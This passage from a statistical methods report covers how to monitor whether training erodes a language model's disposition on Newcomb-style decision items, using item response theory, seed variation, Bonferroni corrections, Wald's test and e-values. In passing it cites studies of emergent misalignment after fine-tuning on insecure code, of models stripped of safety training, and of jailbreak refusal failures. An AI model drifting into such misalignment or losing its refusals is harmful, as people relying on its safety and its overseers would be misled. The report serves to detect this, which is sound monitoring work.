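Evaluators can also write items on which a model gives each answer about half the time, for example by changing the payoffs, but this method has a limit. The informal survey *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* asked models whether they would change their answer to Newcomb's problem if the million-dollar box held $1,001 instead. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing would then be worth $991 under EDT and two-boxing $1,010, so EDT and CDT would both recommend two-boxing and the item could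 not distinguish them. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the prize exceeds about $1,020. Just above that amount, a model may waver because the expected values are close, which would reflect its arithmetic more than its decision theory.

Picking wavering items from a small sample also creates a bias. If the model chooses EDT's option well over half the time on most items, an item where it did so in five of ten answers probably has a true rate somewhat above 50%. Its next ten answers will tend to look like a move towards EDT, even if the model has not changed. The evaluator should choose the items using one batch of baseline answers and compare later checkpoints with a fresh baseline batch. It also makes sense to sample a few answers on items near 0 and 100%, because a complete reversal on one of them would be hard to explain as noise.

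### Letting the model's answers choose the items

Item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams, turns this search for informative items into a formula. In a common version, the probability that a model picks EDT's option on an item is

p = logistic(a(θ − b))

where the logistic function converts log-odds into a probability. For attitude items, θ would be the model's leaning towards EDT, b the leaning at which it picks EDT's option half the time, and a the sharpness with which its answer depends on the leaning. One answer carries information a²p(1 − p) about θ, which peaks when p is 50%. With a = 1, measuring θ to a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers to items at 50%, or about 5,100 to items at 98%.

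Adaptive testing uses the formula to pick questions one by one. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, the procedure starts with a random question and estimates the model's ability from the model's answer. It then asks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a version that stops when the standard error is small enough.

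Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a monitor's task, following models through training. They evaluated between 61 and 94 checkpoints of each of six models on six benchmarks, and measured how much each training curve fluctuated relative to its overall change. With 50 items per benchmark, this ratio was 19.1 for random items scored by ordinary accuracy and 6.5 for adaptive testing. Scoring random items with IRT gave 15.7, so most of the improvement came from choosing the items. Madaan and colleagues had found in 2024 that IRT methods made results noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for methods that give every model the same reduced set of items, but found that adaptive testing made results less noisy.

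These results may not carry over to attitude items. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from the answers of 102 other models, and say that evaluators need to refit them regularly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which fits IRT to answer probabilities and to right and wrong answers, notes that one earlier project used more than 5,000 model records. The formula also represents a model's attitude as one number, but an attitude towards EDT, FDT and CDT has at least two dimensions. If training made copies seem less relevant to a model without changing how it treats predictors, b would change for some items, and a θ calculated from the old values would be wrong.

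Adaptive testing also gives different checkpoints different items, so the evaluator can't compare checkpoints item by item. IRT corrects for differences between items only as accurately as it estimates them. For slow erosion, a more cautious design would choose the most informative items once, at the baseline, and give every checkpoint the same items.

### Held-back items

Published test questions can end up in training data. This inflates scores on capability tests, and NIST responded in July 2026 with an evaluation programme that keeps its datasets away from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For attitude items, the direction of the error is unpredictable. If a model trains on a web page that argues for one-boxing in a particular puzzle, its answer to that puzzle may stay fixed while its answers to unfamiliar puzzles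 drift, and testing with the published items will then miss the erosion.

Evaluators can check for leakage by comparing published items with items that no one outside the evaluation team has seen. In the running example, splitting the 130 items into two halves raises the minimum detectable effect of each half to 6.3 points. The shifts in the two halves would have to differ by 9 points before the evaluator could reliably say that leakage had affected one of them. The check is therefore useful only with many more items or when contamination is severe. Held-back items also don't stop a model from recognising the type of puzzle, as Kimi did even when the prompts avoided the usual words.

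Replacing items during a long training run can shift the score without any change in the model. For example, the score drops by 5 points if the new items attract EDT's answer 5 points less often than the old ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the usual solution from human testing, which is to keep some "anchor" items in every round and hold their estimated parameters constant, so that old and new scores share a scale. A simpler option for a developer that has kept its checkpoints is to test the old baseline on the new items too.

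## Variation between training runs

When a model's attitude score falls by 10 points during training, its developer may want to know whether this model has really changed, and whether the training recipe tends to erode the disposition, so that the next model would probably drift too. Collecting more answers from the model can settle the first question, but the second requires several training runs.

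Training involves chance, so runs of the same recipe differ. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples. Run-to-run variation means the differences between models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. A developer who changes a recipe because one run drifted may be responding to chance rather than to a flaw in the recipe.

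### What another run adds

The shift D that an evaluator measures in one run has three parts:

D = μ + b + e

Here μ is the recipe's average shift over all the runs it could produce, b is this run's departure from that average, and e is answer noise. This model's true shift is μ + b. More answers from this model reduce e and let the evaluator estimate μ + b precisely, but not μ and b separately. A model with a true shift of 6 points may come from a recipe that shifts every model by 6 points, or from an unusual run of a recipe with no average effect.

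Write τ for the standard deviation of b and s for that of e. Over R independent runs, the average of D has variance

τ²/R + s²/R

More answers per run reduce s², but only more runs reduce the first term. (The formula assumes a fresh round of baseline answers for each run. If the runs share a baseline checkpoint and the evaluator reuses one round of answers from it, the noise in that round stays in the average however large R is.)

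The evaluator can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of D across runs, which estimates τ² + s². This requires at least two runs, because one run gives only one value of D. Resampling that run's questions or answers doesn't show how D varies between runs, because every resample comes from the same trained model.

### How many runs a test needs

In the running example, s is 1.6 points with ten answers per item. Let τ be 3 points, which is close to the middle of the measurements on opinion questions described below. The number of runs that detects an average shift of 3 points with 80% power is then

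R = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3² + 1.6²) / 3² ≈ 10

Unlimited answers per item would remove the 1.6² term but reduce the number of runs needed only to about 8. Both run counts assume that the evaluator already knows τ. An evaluator who estimates τ from the same runs should use a t-test, which has a higher cut-off to allow for error in the estimate. The t-test requires 13 runs with ten answers per item, or 10 runs with unlimited answers.

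The table gives the minimum detectable effect for the recipe's average shift, in points.

| Runs | τ known, 10 answers per item | τ known, unlimited answers | τ estimated from the runs, 10 answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 8.4 | no test possible |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 39 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Published work often uses three training runs. Without outside information about τ, three runs can't reliably detect even the full 10-point drift in the running example. An evaluator with a good outside estimate of τ could detect that drift with one run, but only barely.

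The same arithmetic applies to Kimi K2.6, which moved about 17 points towards CDT in its one finished run. If τ were 3 points, the 95% interval for the recipe's average effect would run from about 8 to 26 points, compared with 10 to 24 for this one model. If τ were about 8, a recipe with no average effect could produce a 17-point shift by chance about once in 20 runs. Chance is still unlikely to explain the shift, because every group of mixed answers in that training favoured defection, but the size of the average effect is uncertain.

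An average can also hide erosion. Sullivan and Koller concluded that the wording of their models' reasoning drifted in a different direction in each run. If dispositions do too, half the models may move towards EDT and half towards CDT, leaving the average shift near zero. The evaluator can test the spread instead. If ten runs did not really differ, the standard deviation of their measured shifts would be about 1.6 points and would exceed 2.2 only 5% of the time. With τ at 3 points, the standard deviation would exceed 2.2 more than 90% of the time.

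### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs (standard deviation 0.1 point) and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions (standard deviation 2.4 points). A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs didn't predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

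D'Amour and colleagues measured something closer to a disposition in BERT, an early language model. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving 100 models for each task. On a task that requires matching pronouns to the people they refer to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The correlation between a model's assumptions about the gender of people in various jobs and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the model's accuracy barely predicted it. The training task rewarded correct pronouns but barely constrained reliance on stereotypes, much as a coding reward doesn't constrain how a model answers Newcomb's problem. The researchers conclude that such results are "statements about individual model checkpoints", not about training methods.

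Claims that one model beats another also need stronger evidence because results vary between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for seed variation to an earlier calculation of the probability that medical imaging papers claim a false improvement. Even without that term, the probability was above 5% in 86% of classification papers.

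### Seed variation in fine-tuned language models

Recent measurements on language models show a similar contrast between behavior that training rewards and behavior it leaves unconstrained. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports very little variation between seeds on contest mathematics, the skill it trained, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports very little on medical answers, the skill it trained. In the second paper, the spread was wider on a medical benchmark that was not part of the training.

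Safety behaviour varies more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. That range across five runs implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, some of which is probably answer noise.

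The closest measurement to an attitude score comes from Liu and colleagues, who repeated part of their opinion-mixture study with two more seeds, covering three models, five sequences of training methods and all 11 mixtures of party opinions. The extra seeds changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the added LoRA weights and the answers sampled during reinforcement learning. They scored each model's most probable answer, so random variation in its answers adds nothing to the spread.

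Among the 15 combinations of model and training sequence, the standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, with a median of 3.3. It was 1.2 to 2.3 points when preference optimisation followed supervised fine-tuning. When reinforcement learning followed instead, it was 6.4 points for two of the three models and 2.5 for the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model trains on answers it has sampled itself. In the running example, detecting a 3-point average shift would take 4 runs if the standard deviation were 1.2 points and 53 runs if it were 7.6.

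Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, at first mistook seed variation for a loss of accuracy. They had fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building five more training sets to repair the apparent loss. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have taken about 11 runs of each of the two recipes they were comparing, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would have taken about 40 of each, more than they could afford in either case.

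| What the researchers scored | Runs per recipe | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, D'Amour and colleagues | 50 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated photographs, D'Amour and colleagues | 50 | 2.4 |
| Contest mathematics, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* | 3 | 0.3 |
| Medical answers, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* | 3 | 0.4 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled, Fraser and colleagues | 5 | about 4 in the most extreme case |
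| Agreement with one party's opinions, Liu and colleagues | 3 | 1.2 to 7.6 |
| Greek reasoning questions, Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | 4.4 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If results are normally distributed across runs, an estimate of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 28.

The Greek results may not be normally distributed, since two runs agreed closely and the third scored far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as an occasional failure that might affect about one run in three. Much of the loss was on logic questions. In one model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements it recognised as true from 85% to 17%, because it tended to answer "unknown" instead. They describe this as a shift in the threshold between two answers, not a loss of skill. Changing the seed could similarly shift answers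 to attitude items on which a model is nearly indifferent.

If only some training runs badly erode the disposition, the average shift across runs is a poor guide to the risk. When a third of runs fail in this way, a set of three will include no failures 30% of the time. A developer would need 29 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten fails.

### One seed, two seeds and emergent misalignment

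Seed variation also complicates research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. A judge model scored each model's completions of 240 sentences from 0 to 10, and the shift was the difference in scores between the secure and insecure versions. Two models shifted significantly with both seeds and three with only one. DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted by 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other, and Llama-3.1-70B by 0.99 and 2.06.

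A significant result with one seed and not the other doesn't prove that the seeds differ. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted by 1.34 with the first seed, which wasn't significant, and by 2.29 with the second, which was. The standard error of the first shift must therefore be about 0.7 or more, so the gap of 0.95 between the seeds could be answer noise alone.

The seed may also affect when a shift begins. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose a stopping point based on one run could stop too late in the next.

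Most studies train each model once, so they can't measure variation between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and acknowledges that its intervals omit much of this variation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used three seeds for its main comparison and found misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with an interval from 21% to 35%. Its statistics treat the question as the unit of analysis, so this interval mainly describes how the rate would change with other questions.

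### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

A model's true score also fluctuates within a run, because each batch of examples is different. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion weights and found that accuracy on a set of school science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points.

Heineman and colleagues also tested whether this fluctuation could stand in for run-to-run variation, which takes much more compute to measure. They trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more across the last checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. An R² of 1 would mean that one spread predicts the other perfectly. Measuring the fluctuation requires no extra training,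 so they use it as their estimate of noise.

That shortcut is less safe for attitude scores. Each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before, so scores are serially correlated, and one that is unusually high now will probably still be high at the next checkpoint. In the toy model of practice described earlier, 61% of a displacement remains after the 500 steps between two checkpoints if the tasks use the behaviour often, and 99.95% if they use it rarely. Random movements in an attitude score therefore accumulate almost without limit instead of fading as they do in a practised skill.

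If the true score takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.67 points in each interval, and these steps don't fade, then after 20 intervals the standard deviation between runs will be 0.67 × √20 = 3 points. Each step would be hard to see, since answer noise alone gives the difference between consecutive scores a standard error of 1.6 points. An evaluator who used 0.67 as the standard deviation between runs would plan three runs to detect a 3-point average shift, when the test needs ten. Accumulated random steps also look like a trend, so a test for gradual trends has to allow for them.

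The evaluator can check which case applies by comparing checkpoints at different distances. After allowing for answer noise, differences between checkpoints four intervals apart should vary about twice as much as differences between neighbours if movements accumulate, and by nearly the same amount if they fade quickly. A steady drift shifts all differences across the same number of intervals equally, so it doesn't affect their spread. The check is rough because 20 intervals contain only five separate stretches of four.

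Heineman and colleagues recommend estimating the fluctuation from at least nine checkpoints, so that the estimate is very likely to be less than twice the true value. This criterion is loose, and by their formula two checkpoints already meet it. An evaluator would need about 49 independent scores to get an estimate within 20% of the true value 95% of the time, and more if the scores are serially correlated.

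### Estimating the spread when nobody can repeat the run

Developers are unlikely to repeat a months-long frontier run ten times to measure τ, but they could repeat the recipe on smaller models. If a small model costs 1% as much to train, ten runs cost a tenth of the frontier run. However, the spread may not carry over to the large model. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion weights, so a developer would have learned little about the larger models from repeating seeds on small ones.

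A second substitute is to branch the real run. The developer restarts training from a saved checkpoint several times, with a different data order or sampling seed each time, and compares the branches at the end. Changing one source of chance is probably enough. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a model with 300 million weights for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Any small disturbance seems to change the course of a run.

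Five branches that each cover a tenth of the run take half as much compute as the full run, but extrapolating from them requires an assumption about how the spread in scores grows with length. For example, the branches' true scores might have a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If the random movements are independent over time, the spread grows with the square root of the length, and full runs would have a standard deviation of 3 points. If each run drifts steadily in its own direction, the spread grows in proportion to the length, and the standard deviation would be 9.5 points. Branches of two lengths would help tell these cases apart. With ten answers per item, each branch's score has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the evaluator would need about 100 answers per item to measure a spread of 0.95 points.

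Branches also share everything that happened before they split. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, attribute 49% of the variance in how often their models failed to refuse harmful requests to the pretraining data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Branches that split at post-training would have captured only the 19%. That is the right figure for testing whether later training erodes the disposition of one particular pretrained model, but a claim about the next model, which will have its own pretraining run, also has to account for the 32%.

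Earlier generations of a developer's models are a third source for estimating run-to-run variation, and they need no new training if the developer kept the checkpoints. The evaluator runs the attitude items on each generation at the start and end of the same training stage and compares the shifts. Training recipes also changed between generations, so the spread of these shifts will usually overstate run-to-run variation and make the test conservative. The estimate will be rough because few developers will have more than a handful of comparable generations.

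Pooling across recipes gives a more reliable variance estimate when each recipe has only a few runs. Ten small recipes with two seeds each give ten estimates of the variance, and their average is about as reliable as an estimate from 11 runs of one recipe, provided the true spread is similar for all ten. If the pooled standard deviation of a measured shift were 3.4 points, as in the running example, an evaluator with only one frontier run could test its shift against a threshold of about 7.6 points. A 10-point drift would exceed that threshold, but a 5-point drift could come from a recipe with no average effect, even if sampling more answers established that this particular model had changed.

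## Testing repeatedly as training proceeds

The calculations so far assume one comparison, planned in advance. An evaluator who tests throughout a training run makes many comparisons, and each adds another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results as data arrive while keeping the overall false-alarm rate within its stated limit.

Evaluators need such tests for two jobs. One is to stop collecting answers from a single checkpoint, where the model is fixed, as soon as the result is clear. The other is to monitor the model across checkpoints, where it may change, while keeping false alarms rare over the whole run. A method that does one job doesn't necessarily do the other.

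### How false alarms add up

If an unchanged model goes through 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 20 comparisons in the running example aren't independent because they share the error in the baseline score, so false alarms cluster and the chance of at least one is about 42%.

Repeated tests of one growing sample raise the false-alarm rate less than tests of separate samples do, because each test reuses the earlier data. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces figures that Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. For normally distributed measurements, testing after every new observation gives a false-alarm rate of 19% after 10 tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. An evaluator who keeps adding answers until the difference is significant will eventually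 succeed, even if the model's disposition has not changed.

### Correcting for 20 comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. Each of 20 comparisons is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02. The table shows how this and two other corrections affect the running example, counting only answer noise on the 130 items.

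| Rule | Fall that raises an alarm (points) | Chance of any false alarm in 20 comparisons | Checkpoint at which a comparison has 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.1 | 42% | 9 |
| Cut-off that allows for the shared baseline | 4.7 | 5% | 12 |
| Bonferroni | 4.8 | 3.6% | 13 |
| Shrinking shares, no fixed end | 5.9 at checkpoint 15 | under 5% | 15 |

Bonferroni is slightly too strict here because it ignores the shared baseline. Charles Dunnett worked out exact cut-offs for this situation in the 1950s, for trials that compare several treatments with one control. The method in the last row suits a run of unknown length. It gives checkpoint k a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than 5%, however long training continues. However, it allows two more checkpoints of drift than Bonferroni does.

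The final column describes one comparison on its own. Earlier comparisons can also raise the alarm, so under Bonferroni the chance that at least one has done so passes 80% at checkpoint 11. For very long monitoring, *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes the looser target of limiting the chance of a false alarm within a moving window instead of over all time.

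A correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator makes, including those that are never reported. *RecurSE* (2026) warns that picking the checkpoint with the highest measured score inflates the false-positive rate, and picking the one with the lowest attitude score would do the same. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 5%/36, the next with 5%/35 and so on. It needs all the p-values at once, so it suits an analysis after training better than an alarm during training.

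An evaluator can detect slow drift sooner by making fewer, larger comparisons. Suppose the evaluator tests only checkpoints 5, 10, 15 and 20, and divides the same 27,300 answers equally among them and the baseline, giving 42 answers per item each time. The standard error of a difference halves, to 0.8 points, and the cut-off for four comparisons is only 2.5 standard errors. The 2.5-point fall at checkpoint 5 then raises an alarm 76% of the time, compared with an 11% chance of an alarm by that checkpoint with 20 smaller comparisons. However, a sudden change just after checkpoint 5 would go unnoticed until checkpoint 10.

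### Boundaries and alpha spending

Continuing a medical trial after the answer is clear can harm patients, so medical researchers had to deal with repeated testing long before AI developers did. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing ten times at the 5% level raises the overall false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. A group-sequential test applies the same kind of adjustment to a few planned tests as the sample grows.

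DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim analysis*, compare the two best-known sets of cut-offs. Pocock's cut-off is the same at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and ends close to the ordinary 1.96. The table gives both in standard errors for five equally spaced looks, with the share of the 5% false-positive rate that each has used up by each look.

| Data collected | Pocock cut-off | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off | 5% used, Pocock type | 5% used, O'Brien–Fleming type |
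|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's cut-offs stop sooner when the shift is large, but an evaluator who needed all five looks would want about 35% more answers than in a single test to keep 80% power at the last one. With O'Brien and Fleming's the figure is 6%. (Both are slight overestimates, since they ignore the chance of an earlier detection.)

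The last two columns come from alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets developed after a heart attack trial of 3,837 patients. The trial's board had planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82 against a cut-off of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar, whereas the cut-offs assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. Under alpha spending, researchers fix only a curve in advance, which states how much of the 5% they may have used once a fraction t of the data is in:

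- Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

Evaluators then calculate each cut-off at the time of the look, so neither the number of looks nor their timing has to be fixed in advance. Someone could abuse this by looking more often when a result nears the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that more than doubling the frequency of looks makes little difference to the false-alarm rate, though someone determined to cheat could double that rate.

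In the running example, the method works well within a single checkpoint. The evaluator already has ten baseline answers per item, asks all 130 items once per round, and tests after each of the ten rounds at McPherson's 1.07% level. If the model has drifted by the full 10 points, the test has at least an 85% chance of detecting it within two rounds, which saves four-fifths of the answers. But if all ten rounds are needed, the difference must exceed 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for a single test. Each round should cover every item so that the comparison with the baseline stays paired.

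These boundaries don't apply to a series of checkpoints because they require every look to add data about one unchanging quantity, and successive checkpoints are different models. Splitting the allowed false-positive rate into fixed shares, as the Bonferroni correction does, doesn't require this.

### Wald's test on one question

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, checks the evidence after every answer. An evaluator could use it to test whether a new checkpoint has made the same shift as Kimi K2.6, which chose CDT on one attitude item about 12% of the time before training and about 25% afterwards.

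1. Fix the two rates to be told apart, 12% and 25%, and the two error rates, here 5% for a false alarm and 20% for a miss.
2. Start a running total at zero. For each CDT answer, add ln(0.25/0.12) = 0.734. For any other answer, subtract 0.160, because ln(0.75/0.88) = −0.160.
3. If the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, stop and report a rise.
4. If the total falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56, stop and report no rise.
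5. Otherwise, ask again.

The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a 25% rate of CDT answers fits the data than a 12% rate. Four CDT answers in a row at the start would end the test with an alarm, and ten other answers in a row at the start would end it without one. If the eighth CDT answer came on the 27th try, the total would be 8 × 0.734 − 19 × 0.160 = 2.83, and the test would end with an alarm.

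| Rates to tell apart | Fixed number of answers | Wald's test, average if the rate has risen | Wald's test, average if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 25% | 48 | 30 | 26 |
| 12% and 14% | 1,700 | 1,050 | 770 |

Wald's formulas ignore the small amount by which the total overshoots a boundary, so the true averages are slightly higher. An appendix to *ConSol* (2025) explains that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer answers on average when the true rate equals one of the two being tested. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) proves that when both error rates are equal, the average saving lies between 36% and 75%. It is 41% when both are 20% and 51% when both are 5%, and it approaches 75% only at error rates too small to be practical. The paper's formulas for unequal error rates give savings of 38% and 57% for the error rates chosen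 here, close to those in the table.

Individual tests can run longer than the fixed design, so an evaluator with a budget needs a cap on the number of answers. The table also treats the baseline rate as known. That is reasonable for detecting a rise to 25%, but less so for a rise to 14%, because Kimi's 12% rate before training came from 997 answers and has a standard error of 1 point, half the gap between 12% and 14%. If the evaluator had to measure both checkpoints again, a fixed design for the smaller gap would take about 3,500 answers from each.

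Running Wald's test at each of 20 checkpoints reduces the number of answers needed but still leaves 20 chances of a false alarm. The evaluator can apply a Bonferroni correction by setting the false-alarm rate at 0.25% per checkpoint. A fixed design then needs 97 answers per checkpoint to tell 12% from 25%. Wald's test needs an average of only 30 when nothing has changed, so 20 checkpoints without a shift take about 600 answers instead of 1,940. With the stricter threshold, Wald's test needs many more answers to conclude that a shift has occurred, but only slightly more to conclude that none has.

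### E-values and Ville's inequality

Wald's error rates hold only if the evaluator keeps to the boundaries chosen at the start, a condition that e-values remove. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet against the claim of no change.

Wald's likelihood ratio is an example. A bettor multiplies a stake by 0.25/0.12 = 2.08 after each CDT answer and by 0.75/0.88 = 0.85 after any other. If the rate of CDT answers is still 12%, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 2.08 + 0.88 × 0.85 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If the rate has risen to 25%, the stake tends to grow. Statisticians call the running product of these multipliers an e-process.

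Under Ville's inequality (1939), the product has at most an α chance of *ever* reaching 1/α if nothing has changed. An evaluator who raises the alarm when the product reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies this rule to open-ended model monitoring. Because the bound covers all times at once, the guarantee still holds if the evaluator stops at any time, for any reason. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) gives the example of stopping once the product drops below 0.1.

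This freedom reduces power. The average number of answers before an alarm is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the average growth of the product's logarithm per answer, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains. For a rise from 12% to 25%, that is 3.00/0.0636, or about 47 answers, against 30 for Wald's test. With a budget of 48 answers, the e-value test detects the rise 62% of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed design. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, try to recover most of this loss. After each observation, their procedure calculates the probability that an ordinary test would reject at its planned sample size if no change had occurred, and it stops when that probability is high enough.

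The test's power also depends on which rate the evaluator bets on. If the true rate were 14%, a bet on 25% would lose money on average, and the test would probably never raise an alarm. The evaluator can split the stake between the two rates, because the average of two e-processes is also an e-process. With half on each, detecting a rise to 25% takes about 58 answers instead of 47, and detecting a rise to 14% takes about 2,000. An alarm indicates that the rate has shifted but not by how much, since a bet on the wrong rate can still make money.

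To estimate the size of the erosion, an evaluator can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only at a sample size fixed beforehand. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build a confidence sequence by running one e-process against each possible score and keeping the scores whose e-process hasn't reached 20. They also used earlier models' results to choose each next question, but found that picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

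### Betting across checkpoints

The evaluator can also multiply e-values from successive checkpoints, provided that each uses fresh baseline answers. If the evaluator reused one round of baseline answers, the error in that round would enter every factor, and the product could grow even if the model's disposition had not changed.

Suppose the evaluator spends each checkpoint's 1,300 answers half on that checkpoint and half on the baseline. The measured fall D then has a standard error s of 2.3 points. A bet on a fall of δ points multiplies its stake by

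exp(δD/s² − δ²/(2s²))

If the bettor puts half the stake on a fall of 2.5 points and half on a rise of 2.5 points, the chance of an alarm in the running example passes 80% at about checkpoint 10. Bonferroni reaches that level at checkpoint 11 with about the same number of answers, but its bound on false alarms covers only a run of 20 checkpoints, while the bettor's holds for a run of any length. Betting on shifts of 5 points instead would delay detection to about checkpoint 13. A long stretch without change also delays detection. After ten such checkpoints, the product would typically have shrunk to 0.002, and a later drift would first have to make up that loss. Change-point methods address this by restarting the product.

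Richter, He and colleagues (2024) implement a test of this kind in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They send each prompt to both the baseline and the current model, score the two replies, and use a small neural network, trained on earlier batches, to set the bet on the difference. A tolerance setting makes each bet slightly unfavourable, so that shifts below a chosen size don't raise an alarm. This setting works like the margin in an equivalence test.

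In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning, saved ten checkpoints of each, and tested whether the replies had become more toxic. Larger shifts took fewer prompts to detect, often a few hundred. For the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected a shift within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of trials. False alarms stayed below 5%, but with 24 repetitions per model this means only that each model had at most one, so Ville's inequality is better evidence of the false alarm rate than the experiment is. The changes were deliberate and could be tested with thousands of different prompts, which made them easier to detect than a half-point drift on 130 attitude items would be.

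### Savings measured on language models

Most recent work on language models uses sequential tests to stop early within a single evaluation. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, notes that the savings depend on difficulty. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) measured the savings on existing results from 206 models that answer questions about images, comparing 1,000 pairs of leading models using Pocock's rule. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used all 14,400 and still found no significant difference.

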